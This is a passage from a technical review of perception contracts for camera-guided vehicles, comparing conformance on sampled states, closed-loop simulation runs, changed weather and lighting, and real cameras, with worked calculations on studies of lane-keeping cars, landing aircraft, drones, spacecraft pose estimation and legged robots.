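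The low figure of 53.58% probably results more from the contract than from LaneNet. Under the same requirement, the contracts with two variables scored 90.72% in unsafe regions. The comparison is not exact, because the learner found contracts for 13 of the 18 unsafe regions when it used two variables and for 12 when it used four. Overfitting is a plausible cause. Each region had about 600 fitting images on average, and a decision tree with four variables can draw its boundaries so tightly around the harmless examples that new harmless outputs fall outside. But under the relaxed requirement, the contracts with four variables did better in the unsafe regions.

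The test runs also weight the states very differently from the fitting sample. With this controller and perfect perception, a car that starts 1.2 metres from the centre is within 10 cm of it after about 5.5 seconds and stays there for the remaining 14.5 seconds of the run (calculated here). More than 70% of its images therefore come from within 10 cm of the centre, compared with 8% in a uniform sample. Under the relaxed requirement, the unsafe regions all lie away from the centre or at large angles to the lane, so the scores of 79.59% and 88.57% may depend on a small share of the 320,000 pairs.

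A contract can also expose an error that has no visible effect on the run. In an example from Astorga and colleagues, the car is in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The car then keeps its heading when it should steer right. At low speed the requirement still holds and the car's path looks normal, but at higher speed the same error breaks the requirement. The contract has to hold over the whole range of speeds, so it excludes LaneNet's output in both cases.

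### One contract under both designs

Li and colleagues scored the same contracts on sampled states and along simulated runs. Their first system is an aircraft descending towards a runway at a 3° angle. A neural network finds marked points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from these points. The environment parameters are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

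The second system is a drone that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the team's laboratory, with varying fog and light. It estimates its position and heading with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the drone's state, updates them with a model of the drone's motion, and keeps those that best match each new image.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
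|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the fitting samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Number of fitting samples | 40,000 | at least 5,756 |
| Conformance along test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Number of test runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs that met the safety requirement | 30 | 20 |
| Runs that stayed in the computed reachable set | 29 | 20 |

All these figures are for the environments left after refinement. The percentages in the first row are just above the fitting targets of 91% and 72%, so the question is why the runs scored higher than the targets.

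For the aircraft, a likely reason is that the fitting samples cover a broad set of states, whereas the controller holds the aircraft close to its intended path. If, for example, 99% of outputs conform near the path and 85% elsewhere, the overall rate would be 92% for a sample with half its states near the path and 98.6% for a run that spends 97% of its time there.

Such differences arise even though the contract's radius varies with the state. If the radius could be any function of the state, quantile regression would put about 91% of outputs inside the contract in every state, and the mix of states would not matter. A smooth function with few parameters reaches 91% only on average, because its radius is too large in some states and too small in others. The landing runs may have stayed mostly in states where the radius is too large.

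Luck is another possible explanation, because each run takes place in a single environment. As an extreme case, suppose that perception fails throughout in 7.6% of the environments and never in the rest. The probability that thirty randomly chosen environments include no bad ones is then 9% (calculated here), so the landing result could depend partly on which light conditions were drawn. Under the same assumption, luck is an improbable explanation for the drone result. At most one of the drone's 20 flights could have taken place in a bad environment, and with 27.6% of environments bad, the probability of that is just over 1%.

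The mix of states explains less in the drone's case, because Li and colleagues drew the fitting samples along the planned flight path to resemble real flights. They do not explain the 21-point rise, but the particle filter's memory may be one cause. They note that the filter's accuracy may improve over time and that sharp turns can affect it. The filter's output therefore depends on how the drone reached its current state. A contract treats the observer as a function of only the current state and environment, so two samples with the same states can differ in whether they satisfy it.

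The run outcomes provide a separate check. A run in which every output conforms cannot leave the reachable set, so the landing that left it must have contained at least one violation. That landing still met the safety requirement because the reachable set lies inside the required region with some margin. With 30 safe landings out of 30, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and with 20 safe flights out of 20 it could be as high as 13.9% (both calculated here).

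All the landings also began in a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. For a larger box, 30 metres long and 40 metres high, the method returned a counterexample instead of a contract.

### When runs score lower

Closed-loop runs can score lower than random samples, because the controller steers the vehicle towards the lane centre, where the strict lane-keeping contracts fail. Suppose such a contract has a precision of zero within 10 cm of the centre and 95% elsewhere. Its overall precision would be 87% on a uniform sample of positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre, but 26% on the 20-second run described above, in which the vehicle spends 14.5 seconds within 10 cm of the centre.

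The route can also lead through places where perception is difficult. Geng and colleagues simulated a small racing car that takes a corner in a corridor. Most of its perception errors occur near that corner, which every run has to pass. A sample spread evenly over a long corridor would contain few images from near the corner.

Errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose that an observer violates its contract on 1% of images near the intended path and on 60% away from it. Suppose also that each violation near the path pushes the vehicle off it, and each conforming output brings the vehicle back. The vehicle then spends 2.4% of its time off the path, and the violation rate over the run is also 2.4%, whereas samples taken only along the intended path would give 1%. If the observer instead violates its contract on 99% of images off the path, the vehicle spends half its time there and the violation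 rate is 50%. The lane-keeping car at the edge of its lane, facing outwards, is in a state like this.

A score from closed-loop runs also depends on the controller. Miao and colleagues' three steering methods led to very different numbers of failures with the same camera and networks. The runs have to be repeated whenever the controller changes, but a precision map can remain useful if the contract stays the same.

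The two kinds of data can be combined. Let pᵢ be the conformance in region i, from random samples, and wᵢ the share of time that the vehicle spends there, from runs. If the observer depends only on the current state and environment, and the mix of states and environments within each region is the same in both data sets, then

conformance along runs = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If this sum differs clearly from the conformance counted directly along the runs, that would suggest the regions do not capture something, such as the memory of a particle filter. The regional scores also help with states that runs rarely reach. If the vehicle enters a region in one run out of 100, a test with 30 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. A uniform design such as that of Hsieh and colleagues provides 300 images in every region, however rarely runs reach it.

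### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

All 45 test scenarios of Miao and colleagues (2026) had ended badly without the correction, so they are neither a random sample nor typical runs. The corrected car still failed in 12 of them (27%), but this figure does not estimate how often it fails in general. Selecting such scenarios makes it possible to study the consequences of perception errors with few runs. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car did not become safer simply by stopping or crawling.

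Geng and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch between samples and runs by using runs both to compute the error bounds and to test them. They simulated 4,000 runs for each of two systems and used half for each purpose. In the first system, a network estimates a car's position in a valley from blurred images over 90 steps. The second is the racing car, which uses laser scans instead of a camera and drives for 50 steps.

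The target was for 95% of runs to have no violation at any step. For the valley car, between 94.7% and 96.1% of the 2,000 test runs met this target condition across twelve versions of the bounds, which differ in the number of regions and in how they divide up the allowed misses. Random variation in a sample of this size is about half a percentage point, so the lowest result is consistent with the target. For the racing car, the twelve results were between 96.6% and 97.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the union bound over the regions, which is conservative.

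These are percentages of whole runs. If 95% of the valley car's 90-step runs have no violation, the share of single outputs that conform could be anywhere from 95% to 99.94% (calculated here).

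## Tests under changed roads, light and weather

Most simulation tests of perception contracts use the same roads, light and weather for fitting and for testing. A simulator can change these conditions while keeping the vehicle in the same place, so researchers still know the true state and any change in the observer's output must come from the environment. Some researchers have kept the old contract and counted its errors under the new conditions, while others have fitted a new contract and compared its size with the old one's.

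### One road for fitting, three for testing

Astorga and colleagues fitted lane contracts to images from a simulated scene with one road and tested them in a scene with three roads. They compared their decision trees with the ball-shaped contracts of Hsieh and colleagues, using LaneNet, a constant speed and the relaxed safety requirement for both. Precision is again the share of outputs that the contract correctly classifies as harmless or unsafe.

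| | Tree, two errors | Tree, four values | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| **Safe regions** | | | |
| Harmless fitting outputs inside, average | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Harmless fitting outputs inside, worst region | 100% | 99.62% | 64.16% |
| Precision on three roads, average | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| Precision on three roads, worst region | 98.99% | 98.79% | 71.41% |
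| **Unsafe regions** | | | |
| Harmless fitting outputs inside, average | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
| Harmless fitting outputs inside, worst region | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision on three roads, average | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |
| Precision on three roads, worst region | 72.34% | 80.85% | 0% |

The balls did much worse than the trees on the three roads, but they were already poor on the old road, so the change of road is not the reason. In a safe region all fitting outputs are harmless, so the share of them inside the contract is also the precision on the fitting data. For the balls, this share averaged 94.68% and was 64.16% in the worst region, and both figures were higher on the three roads. In the unsafe regions, the balls contained only about half of the harmless fitting outputs on average, and none in at least one region, so a score of 0% on new roads is unsurprising.

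The trees' scores fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the safe regions. New images of the original road would probably have lowered them somewhat too, because the learner builds each tree around the fitting images. Astorga and colleagues do not report a score for such images, so the effect of the road cannot be isolated. The closest substitute is their test on closed-loop runs, for which they fitted the trees to a mix of road types. Compared with the road test, the trees scored almost the same in the safe regions but 8 to 17 percentage points lower in the unsafe regions. The road test sampled positions evenly, so the choice of states probably affected these scores more than the road did.

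The averages may also somewhat overstate how well the trees do compared with the balls. The learner found no contract with two variables in 2 of the 40 regions, and none with four variables in 7. These may be the hardest regions, and only the balls' averages include them.

### Scores for mixed conditions

Hsieh and colleagues narrowed the conditions, measuring precision first on a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads and then on the two-lane road alone. More outputs lay inside the contract on the two-lane road, as its darker precision maps show. They attribute this to LaneNet's outputs scattering less when the surroundings vary less, so that a ball of the same radius contains more of them.

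This can't be the whole explanation if the contract stayed the same. Precision on an even mix of three roads is the average of the precisions on each road, so testing on the two-lane road alone raises the score only if LaneNet conforms less often, on average, on the two wider roads. Hsieh and colleagues may also have refitted the balls for the two-lane road, since they list separate computing times for one and for three road types. A ball centred on the outputs from a single road would contain more of that road's outputs. The maps show colours rather than numbers, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

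Hsieh and colleagues fitted and tested their contracts on the full mix of day and dawn images and crop fields. They gave no separate scores for dawn or for any crop stage, so their results can't be compared across light conditions or crops.

Accuracy can differ greatly between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. With equal numbers of both, the pooled accuracy would be 72.56%, about 19 percentage points from the accuracy in either condition.

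Errors also cluster in time, because darkness lasts for many images in a row, and pooling hides this. Suppose five wrong headings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway, and errors are independent within each lighting condition. At the pooled accuracy, the probability that the next five headings are all wrong is 0.16%. In the dark it is 2.1%, and averaged over equal periods of light and dark it is 1.0%, more than six times the pooled figure (calculated here).

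Watson and colleagues therefore model each condition separately. For every true state, they count how often the network gives each possible output in bright images, and again in dark ones. These frequencies give the probability of moving from one state to the next in each condition. They then join stretches of bright and dark taxiing into a longer route and calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. If the order of the stretches is unknown, they can compute an upper bound on this probability that holds for any order. A contract could also have separate sets for each condition, but the vehicle would then need a way to identify which condition it is in.

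### Light and glare during landing

Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light in their landing simulation from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun to the runway from about −6° to 34°. They treated a brightness of 1.0 and an angle of 0° as normal. Their method removed conditions over 12 rounds until it could prove the landings safe, and they mapped conformance over the conditions that remained.

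Many of the removed conditions have a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15, but some are near normal brightness. At a brightness of 0.95 to 1.1 and a sun angle of roughly 14° to 23°, glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the marked points on it. At the same sun angles, perception works reliably at a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light.

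Perception works in dim light with the sun at 20°, but testing one factor at a time would miss this. Starting from normal conditions, an engineer who only dimmed the light would find many failures, and one who only moved the sun would encounter glare. Together, these results would suggest that combining the two changes is even worse.

Li and colleagues also simulated flights in the conditions that their method had removed. Eight of 10 landings left the required region, which in practice means the aircraft has to abort the approach. For the racing drone, the accepted conditions form a roughly circular area around clear air and full light. In the thicker fog or weaker light outside this area, 19 of 20 flights failed. All the simulated flights of both aircraft in the accepted conditions met the requirement.

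The failure rates outside the accepted set are uncertain because there were so few flights. Their 95% lower bounds are 49% for the landings and 78% for the drone (calculated here). Li and colleagues drew the conditions at random from everything outside the set, so most of the drone's flights may have taken place in fog or darkness far beyond the boundary. Conditions just outside it could be much less dangerous. The method removes conditions in which it cannot prove safety, and the two successful landings suggest that some of these may be harmless.

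These tests counted failed flights rather than contract violations. Because the accepted contract is correct, every failed flight that started in the permitted starting area must have contained at least one violation. The number and size of the violations are unknown.

### Higher conformance for a narrower claim

Removing the conditions with poor estimates raises conformance without improving perception. The table shows this for an experiment by Li and colleagues that started with 80,000 samples.

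| Rounds of removal | Samples left | Conformance among the samples left | Share of all 80,000 samples both kept and inside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% | 69.8% |

The last column, calculated for this report, counts samples from removed conditions as not covered. Its values fall by 16 percentage points, while the reported conformance rises by 3.

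Leaving some light conditions out of the contract can still be worthwhile. Li and colleagues found that the contract's sets became smaller at each stage, which makes safety easier to prove. A proof for most kinds of light is more useful than a contract for all kinds that is too loose to prove anything. But the percentage then has to be reported with the conditions it applies to, and someone has to check those conditions before each landing. A pilot can work out the sun's angle from the time and the runway's direction. The brightness scale is a simulator setting, so engineers would first have to relate it to light that an instrument can measure.

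The result also covers only the factors that the researchers varied. Li and colleagues report doing a similar landing analysis for fog and rain but omit it for lack of space. In the simulated driving tests of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. But one of the paper's problem cases took place in ideal weather, with no cloud, rain or fog, so a list of permitted weather conditions would not exclude it. An obstruction partly blocked the view, so the perception system detected its target late and its neural networks disagreed more.

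### Larger contracts in fog

If researchers refit the contract for each condition, worse perception leads to larger sets instead of more violations. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) describes this for drones that fly in formation and estimate their relative positions by matching features in their camera images. The contract allows the estimated distance r̂ to differ from the true distance r by a factor of at most √a in either direction:

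r / √a ≤ r̂ < r · √a.

For a = 1.21, a drone 10 metres away may appear to be between 9.1 and 11 metres away. For a = 4, it may appear to be between 5 and 20 metres away.

The researchers placed two simulated drones 2 to 20 metres apart at each of five fog levels and chose *a* so that 99% or 90% of the estimates satisfied the contract. The required *a* grew faster than exponentially with fog density, and grew more for 99% coverage than for 90%. In thick fog, *a* became too large for their safety theorem, which requires fairly fine distance estimates to guarantee that any starting formation is safe.

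The cause is the matching step. The system needs about eight pairs of matching features to estimate position accurately. In a simulated mountain landscape, only one pair remained at one of the higher fog levels, although the drones were in the same relative position as in clear air. The effect of fog also varied between the three landscapes tested, so a fog limit derived in one place may not suit another.

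The researchers chose 99% coverage for every fog level in this experiment. If they had used the clear-air contract throughout, the same perception errors would have appeared as a violation rate that rose with the fog. A conformance figure for bad weather is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the contract.

### Following a car in fog and rain

Miao and colleagues tested their correction for perception errors on 45 of 54 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. The 54 scenarios combine their three steering methods with three roads (a left curve, a right curve and a straight lane) and six kinds of weather. Fog and rain decrease from weather 1 to weather 5, and weather 6 is clear.

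With the true state in place of the camera's estimates, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the estimates, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction rescued 33 of the other 45:

| Weather | Left curve | Right curve | Straight | Total rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most fog and rain) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
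| 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| 5 (least fog and rain) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |

The correction always worked in the mildest of the five bad weathers. Across the other four, its success did not rise steadily as fog and rain decreased. It rescued more scenarios in weather 2 than in weather 3 or 4, which have less of both. With nine scenarios per weather, chance could easily produce such differences. If the five failures in weathers 2 and 3 were divided at random, a split at least as uneven as one to four would occur 29% of the time (calculated here). The shape of the road may matter as much as the weather, since seven of the 12 remaining failures happened on the left curve. Because fog and rain change together, the table can't separate their effects.

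Miao and colleagues trained the inverse contract behind the correction on 20 kinds of weather, but they do not break down its 91.2% test result by weather. If each kind made up an equal share of the test data, coverage could be 100% in 18 of them and only 12% in the other two.

The inverse contract also had few training examples of the car near the lane edge or close to the vehicle in front, because Miao and colleagues collected the data with a safe controller, which presumably kept the car away from both. A car with poor perception gets into these positions more often.

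The paper is from 2026, but the experiments are older. A draft by Miao and colleagues, online by 2024, contains the same table of scenarios and the same 91.2% result.

### Did the violations cause the failures?

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the violations they found in the logs. They do not report a similar check of the 33 rescued scenarios.

Without that check, the finding is weak, because the rescued runs probably contained violations too. If violations occurred independently at the average rate of 8.8%, a run of 50 steps would have a 99% chance of at least one, and one run that Miao and colleagues plot lasts at least 280 steps. But violations tend to cluster, so some runs may have had none. The share of runs with violations that ended badly could be anywhere from 27% (12 of 45), if every rescued run had a violation, to 100% (12 of 12), if none did.

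Some violations are harmless because the correction steers and brakes as if the most dangerous state in the predicted set were the true one. Suppose the vehicle in front is 20 metres away. If the predicted set runs from 12 to 18 metres, it misses the true distance, but the car behaves as if the gap were 12 metres and is merely too cautious. A set from 25 to 30 metres counts equally as a violation, but the car may then brake too late.

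Under Miao and colleagues' theorem, the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and the ranking of states by danger is right. A failure therefore implies a violation or a wrong ranking. The violations found in all 12 failures are consistent with the theorem, but they do not show how often a violation leads to a failure. The ranking may also have been wrong, since Miao and colleagues set its weights by trial and error.

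A car that is already leaving its lane gets into unusual positions where perception is more likely to fail, so some of the violations may have happened because the car was leaving its lane. Researchers could test this in the simulator by repeating each failed run and adding the true state to the predicted set whenever it is missing. If the car then stayed safe, the missing states were responsible, but a crash would mean there was another cause, such as the ranking.

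## Tests with real cameras and real imagery

The most direct way to test a contract derived from simulation is to count how many real images violate it. Such counts are very rare. A spacecraft study from November 2026 comes closest, although it has no controller in the loop. Other researchers have fitted and tested contracts on real data, compared average errors in simulation and reality, or counted crashes.

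A system can crash rarely and still violate its perception contract often. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the perception gap, the difference between simulated and real observations in the same state, from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same controller does its task in simulation and in reality. A tolerant controller can keep the performance gap small even when the perception gap is large.

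### Synthetic calibration, real photographs

A satellite that inspects or repairs another spacecraft has to estimate that spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation). Labelled photographs from orbit are hard to obtain, so engineers calibrate on rendered images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures how well such a calibration holds on real images.

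A neural network locates 11 known points on the spacecraft and gives a confidence for each. An image's score is the largest product of confidence and pixel error among the 11 points. Conformal calibration on synthetic images turns these scores into a threshold τ. The method then draws a disk around each located point, with radius τ divided by the confidence. It accepts every pose that would put all 11 points inside their disks, so it amounts to an inverse perception contract.

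Chenni and colleagues applied it to 9,531 photographs of a spacecraft mock-up in a laboratory. The 6,740 "Lightbox" images have diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. In the 2,791 "Sunlamp" images, a direct lamp causes glare and strong reflections.

| Allowed miss rate | Lightbox: true pose outside the set | Lightbox: outside a non-empty set | Sunlamp: true pose outside the set | Sunlamp: outside a non-empty set |
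|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | – | 3.2% | – |
| 10% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 89.4% | 40.9% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 43.5% | 98.5% | 26.0% |

The contract held at an allowed miss rate of 5% and failed at 10% and above. At 30%, the threshold is based on an ordinary synthetic image, on which the network is very accurate. The median disk radius at this setting was below 4 pixels in two example photographs, and almost every Sunlamp image has errors too large for that. At 5%, the threshold is based on the worst synthetic images, and few real images have larger errors than those. The synthetic data can't be used to predict where between these settings the contract starts to fail, so a successful test at one allowed miss rate is weak evidence that the contract will hold at another.

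An empty set means that no pose fits all 11 disks, so the satellite can reject the image. A non-empty set that excludes the true pose gives no such warning. At an allowed miss rate of 10%, rejecting the images with empty sets would leave a violation rate of 9% for Lightbox but 22% for Sunlamp (calculated here).

Chenni and colleagues then repeated the calibration on synthetic images that another network had altered to look like the photographs. At the 10% setting, the violation rate fell to between 6.4% and 7.6%, and the rate of misses with a non-empty set fell to about 3%. However, the median disk radius in the two examples grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. On Lightbox, the median error of the resulting position estimate rose from 2.6 to 11.8 cm. The network that altered the images had trained on the test photographs, though without their labels, which a real mission could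 not do in advance.

### A few frames of delay

Sun and colleagues trained and tested their inverse contract on real flights, so there was no gap between simulation and reality. They produced a distribution shift by changing one software setting.

Their quadcopter searches for a landing pad with a printed marker. Its camera takes 60 pictures per second, and standard software computes the pad's position relative to the camera. The program converts this into room coordinates using the quadcopter's own pose, which a Vicon motion capture system measures. The team measured the pad's true position beforehand and recorded the 5,000 training samples on flights with varied positions and speeds.

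The camera and the motion capture system are not synchronised, and Sun and colleagues identify this as the main source of error. If the program combines an older image with a newer pose, the pad appears to have moved by the distance that the quadcopter flew in between. A larger camera buffer, which holds more frames before the program reads them, makes the images older. The contract came from data with a buffer of one frame, and Sun and colleagues tested it with up to five:

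| Buffer size | Extra delay | Extra shift at 1 m/s | Error of the inverse contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0 ms | 0 cm | 0.19% |
| 2 frames | 17 ms | 1.7 cm | 0.93% |
| 3 frames | 33 ms | 3.3 cm | 2.05% |
| 4 frames | 50 ms | 5.0 cm | 4.07% |
| 5 frames | 67 ms | 6.7 cm | 11.05% |

The two middle columns were calculated for this report and assume that each additional buffered frame adds 1/60 of a second of delay. The quadcopter has to switch off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's centre in each horizontal direction, and the shift at five frames is larger than that. If the camera is also rotating at 30° per second, it turns 2° in 67 ms, which shifts the apparent position of a pad 2 metres away by another 7 cm.

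The contract takes the quadcopter's velocity as an input, so it may have learned to correct for the usual delay. With a longer delay, the same correction would be too small.

The 0.19% rate must come from more than the roughly 300 measurements that Sun and colleagues describe. With 300 measurements, the four higher rates would correspond to about 3, 6, 12 and 33 misses. The difference between three and six misses could easily be chance, but the rise to 33 is too large for that. The room, the pad and the camera stayed the same throughout, so a contract for real hardware also has to specify sensor timing.

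#### What the landings tested

With the contract, the quadcopter landed safely in all 10 attempts, each with the pad in a different place. A baseline without the contract succeeded in one of 10. The program lands only if the contract's ellipsoid fits into the landing box, and otherwise flies closer and measures again. The baseline used the same program with a tiny ellipsoid around every estimate, so it always acted on its first measurement. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of the contract's correction to the estimate with that of the additional measurements. A third program that always measured several times could have separated the two.

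Only measurements with a small ellipsoid lead to a landing, so their violation rate is more relevant to safety than the rate in the table, which covers all measurements. A small ellipsoid misses the true position more easily if the network underestimates its error. Sun and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the small ellipsoids.

### Similar average errors

*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints* (Miao, Shen and Mitra, 2025) compares the same observer in simulation and in real flight. The researchers walked around an indoor drone course with a camera for about five minutes per track and used roughly 1,500 photographs to build FalconGym, a simulator that renders realistic views from any position. The observer consists of a network, trained on rendered views, that estimates the drone's pose, and a Kalman filter that combines these estimates with measurements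 of acceleration. To compare its errors, they flew ten laps of each track in both settings, using a controller that was given the drone's true state.

| Track | Position error, simulated | Position error, real | Heading error, simulated | Heading error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 21.8 cm | 22.1 cm | 4.1° | 6.0° |
| U-turn | 32.3 cm | 33.6 cm | 7.6° | 12.6° |
| Figure-8 | 24.0 cm | 26.2 cm | 6.4° | 9.0° |
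| Average | 26.0 cm | 27.3 cm | 6.0° | 9.2° |

Miao, Shen and Mitra conclude that perception performs similarly in both settings. The average error in reality is 5% larger for position but about 50% larger for heading. A contract that limits both errors could therefore fail more often in reality, even if position errors were distributed identically in both settings.

Similar averages do not imply similar conformance for position either, because conformance depends on how many errors exceed the limit. If the limit is 50 cm and all simulated errors are below it, the violation rate in simulation is zero. If 90% of the real errors are 20 cm and 10% are 93 cm, their average equals the measured 27.3 cm, but the violation rate is 10%. An average of 27.3 cm is compatible with any violation rate from zero to almost 55% at this limit.

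With a controller that used camera images and the estimated pose, the drone passed 115 of 120 real gates. All five failures occurred at the second gate of the U-turn track. If the drone attempted that gate once per lap, it failed in half of its attempts. The average position error on the track was only 1.3 cm larger than in simulation, so the average did not reveal the problem. Miao, Shen and Mitra found visual flaws in their simulator near that gate. When they replaced a real image with the flawed rendering of the same view, the controller's commands changed markedly. Because this controller also uses the image directly, the pose estimate need not have violated its contract for the drone to fail.

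In driving too, the perception gap can depend on position. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a lane error of 5.4 pixels in the centre lane and 12 to 13 pixels at the right margin, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the camera's placement exactly.

FalconGym came close to counting how many real pose estimates violate a perception contract. Miao, Shen and Mitra fitted a band to about 10,000 simulated pose estimates, with limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the error, and used it to train the controller. They did not count how many real estimates fell outside the band. They also compared hundreds of real images per track with renderings of the same views, but only for visual similarity. Running the observer on both images in each pair and checking both outputs against the band would show directly how often an output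 conforms in simulation but fails in reality.

Similar pairs exist for road scenes. Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic data set, repeats frame by frame the camera path of KITTI's real driving footage. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses these pairs to examine three fixed networks, for steering, drivable area and lane lines. Because both images in a pair have the same viewpoint, a difference in output cannot come from differences in vehicle position.

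### A margin from simulation on a real robot

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrated a safety margin in simulation and used it unchanged on a four-legged robot. A pre-trained network uses depth-camera data to draw boxes around chairs, and the robot enlarges each box by the margin before planning its path.

To set the margin, they simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each. For every room, they computed the smallest margin that would enclose all visible chairs from each of 2,000 robot positions. Conformal calibration with a target of 85% of rooms gave a margin of 73 cm. For comparison, the margin that allows the same miss rate on average over rooms and positions was only 2 cm, because most views need almost no enlargement.

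The real tests used 30 layouts of four to eight chairs, all of types not used in calibration. With the 73 cm margin, the robot stayed safe in 27 layouts. With the 2 cm margin, it hit a chair in half the layouts, and in every trial its map showed free space where a chair stood. Dixit and colleagues conclude that their guarantee holds on hardware. A result of 27 safe layouts out of 30 is consistent with the 85% target, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 76% at 95% confidence (calculated here).

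Each run with a wrong map counts as a violation of the 2 cm margin. Wrong maps occurred in 54% of simulated runs and 100% of runs in the real room. This increase may not come from the camera, because the real layouts had more chairs and included narrow passages and hidden chairs. Brief errors also become lasting ones, because the map treats a place as free once any view has shown it as free. If 15% of views contained an error and views were independent, 80% of runs with ten views would produce a wrong map (calculated here).

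### Runways from photographs

For aircraft landing, Google Earth provides images that lie between a rendered scene and real video, because a computer draws the view from the aircraft using photographs of the runway and its surroundings. Li and colleagues (2025) used such views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. They varied the brightness from 0.6 to 1 and the snow cover from 0 to 0.4, with full brightness and no snow as the normal condition. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and must converge to within 3.6 metres of its intended path.

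Li and colleagues found contracts, and conditions under which the proof of convergence succeeds, for both the Google Earth views and a fully rendered airport. Their method can therefore handle the textures of real airports. However, they fitted contracts to each image source separately, so they did not test whether a contract from the rendered airport would hold on Google Earth. Google Earth also lacks the motion blur, exposure changes and delays of a camera on an aircraft.

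*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) is a runway data set that includes real landing footage. Most of its images are synthetic with automatic labels, and the real ones have manual labels. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) trains runway detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and applies conformal prediction to a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images. A combined result for such a set can hide poor performance on the real images.

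*LARD 2.0* (2026) introduces a measure of detection quality for specified operating conditions and leaves uncertainty guarantees as a possible addition. Testing a landing contract would also require labels for the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that both versions of LARD lack continuous records of this position. Researchers can use either version to check whether a box contains the runway in the image, but not whether an estimated position is within a few metres of the true one.

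Hand labels cannot easily fill this gap. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears 22.5 pixels wide from 2 km away. If the label is one pixel too narrow, the distance calculated from the width is about 90 metres too large. At 500 metres, the same mistake causes an error of almost 6 metres (all calculated here), more than the 3.6 metres that Li and colleagues allow.

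Zhu and colleagues built a simulator that records the aircraft's exact position with every image. They caution that realistic rendering alone does not show that an error model from simulation applies to real approaches, so they also measure how closely simulated scenes resemble real ones. However, two images can look alike and still lead to different position errors.

### Errors in the ground truth

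A simulator provides the exact true state, but on real hardware another instrument has to measure it, so that instrument's errors affect the measured violation rate. Let a be the observer's error and b the reference instrument's error, both relative to the true state. The researcher can measure only a − b.

The table shows the effect on an observer whose errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The contract allows errors of up to 5 cm in either direction (calculated here).

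| Reference | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.2% |
| Random error, standard deviation 1 cm | 2.5% |
| Random error, standard deviation 2 cm | 7.7% |
| Clock offset of 20 ms at a constant 1 m/s | 6.7% |

Random label errors usually raise the measured violation rate when true violations are rare, because many more outputs lie just inside the limit than just outside it. If researchers also fit the contract to noisy labels, its sets become larger than necessary. The contract then holds more often than measured, but it is harder to prove correct.

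Reference errors can also hide violations. If researchers reconstruct the true path from the same images that the observer uses, a wrong scale or a distorted lens may affect the reconstructed path and the observer's estimate in the same way. The shared error then cancels in a − b, and the test counts a wrong estimate as correct.

Accurate timing matters more than accurate position measurement in these tests, because motion capture has very small spatial errors. Miao, Shen and Mitra cite an average of about 0.15 mm for their Vicon system. At 1 metre per second, a timing offset of one frame at 60 frames per second causes an error of 17 mm, more than a hundred times as much.

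A clock offset adds no error while the vehicle hovers, but once the vehicle moves it adds an error that grows with speed and changes sign when the vehicle reverses direction. Plotting the measured error against velocity gives a line whose slope is the offset in seconds. A real delay in the observer produces the same line, so the plot does not show whether the label or the estimate is late. A flashing light that both systems record can distinguish these two cases.

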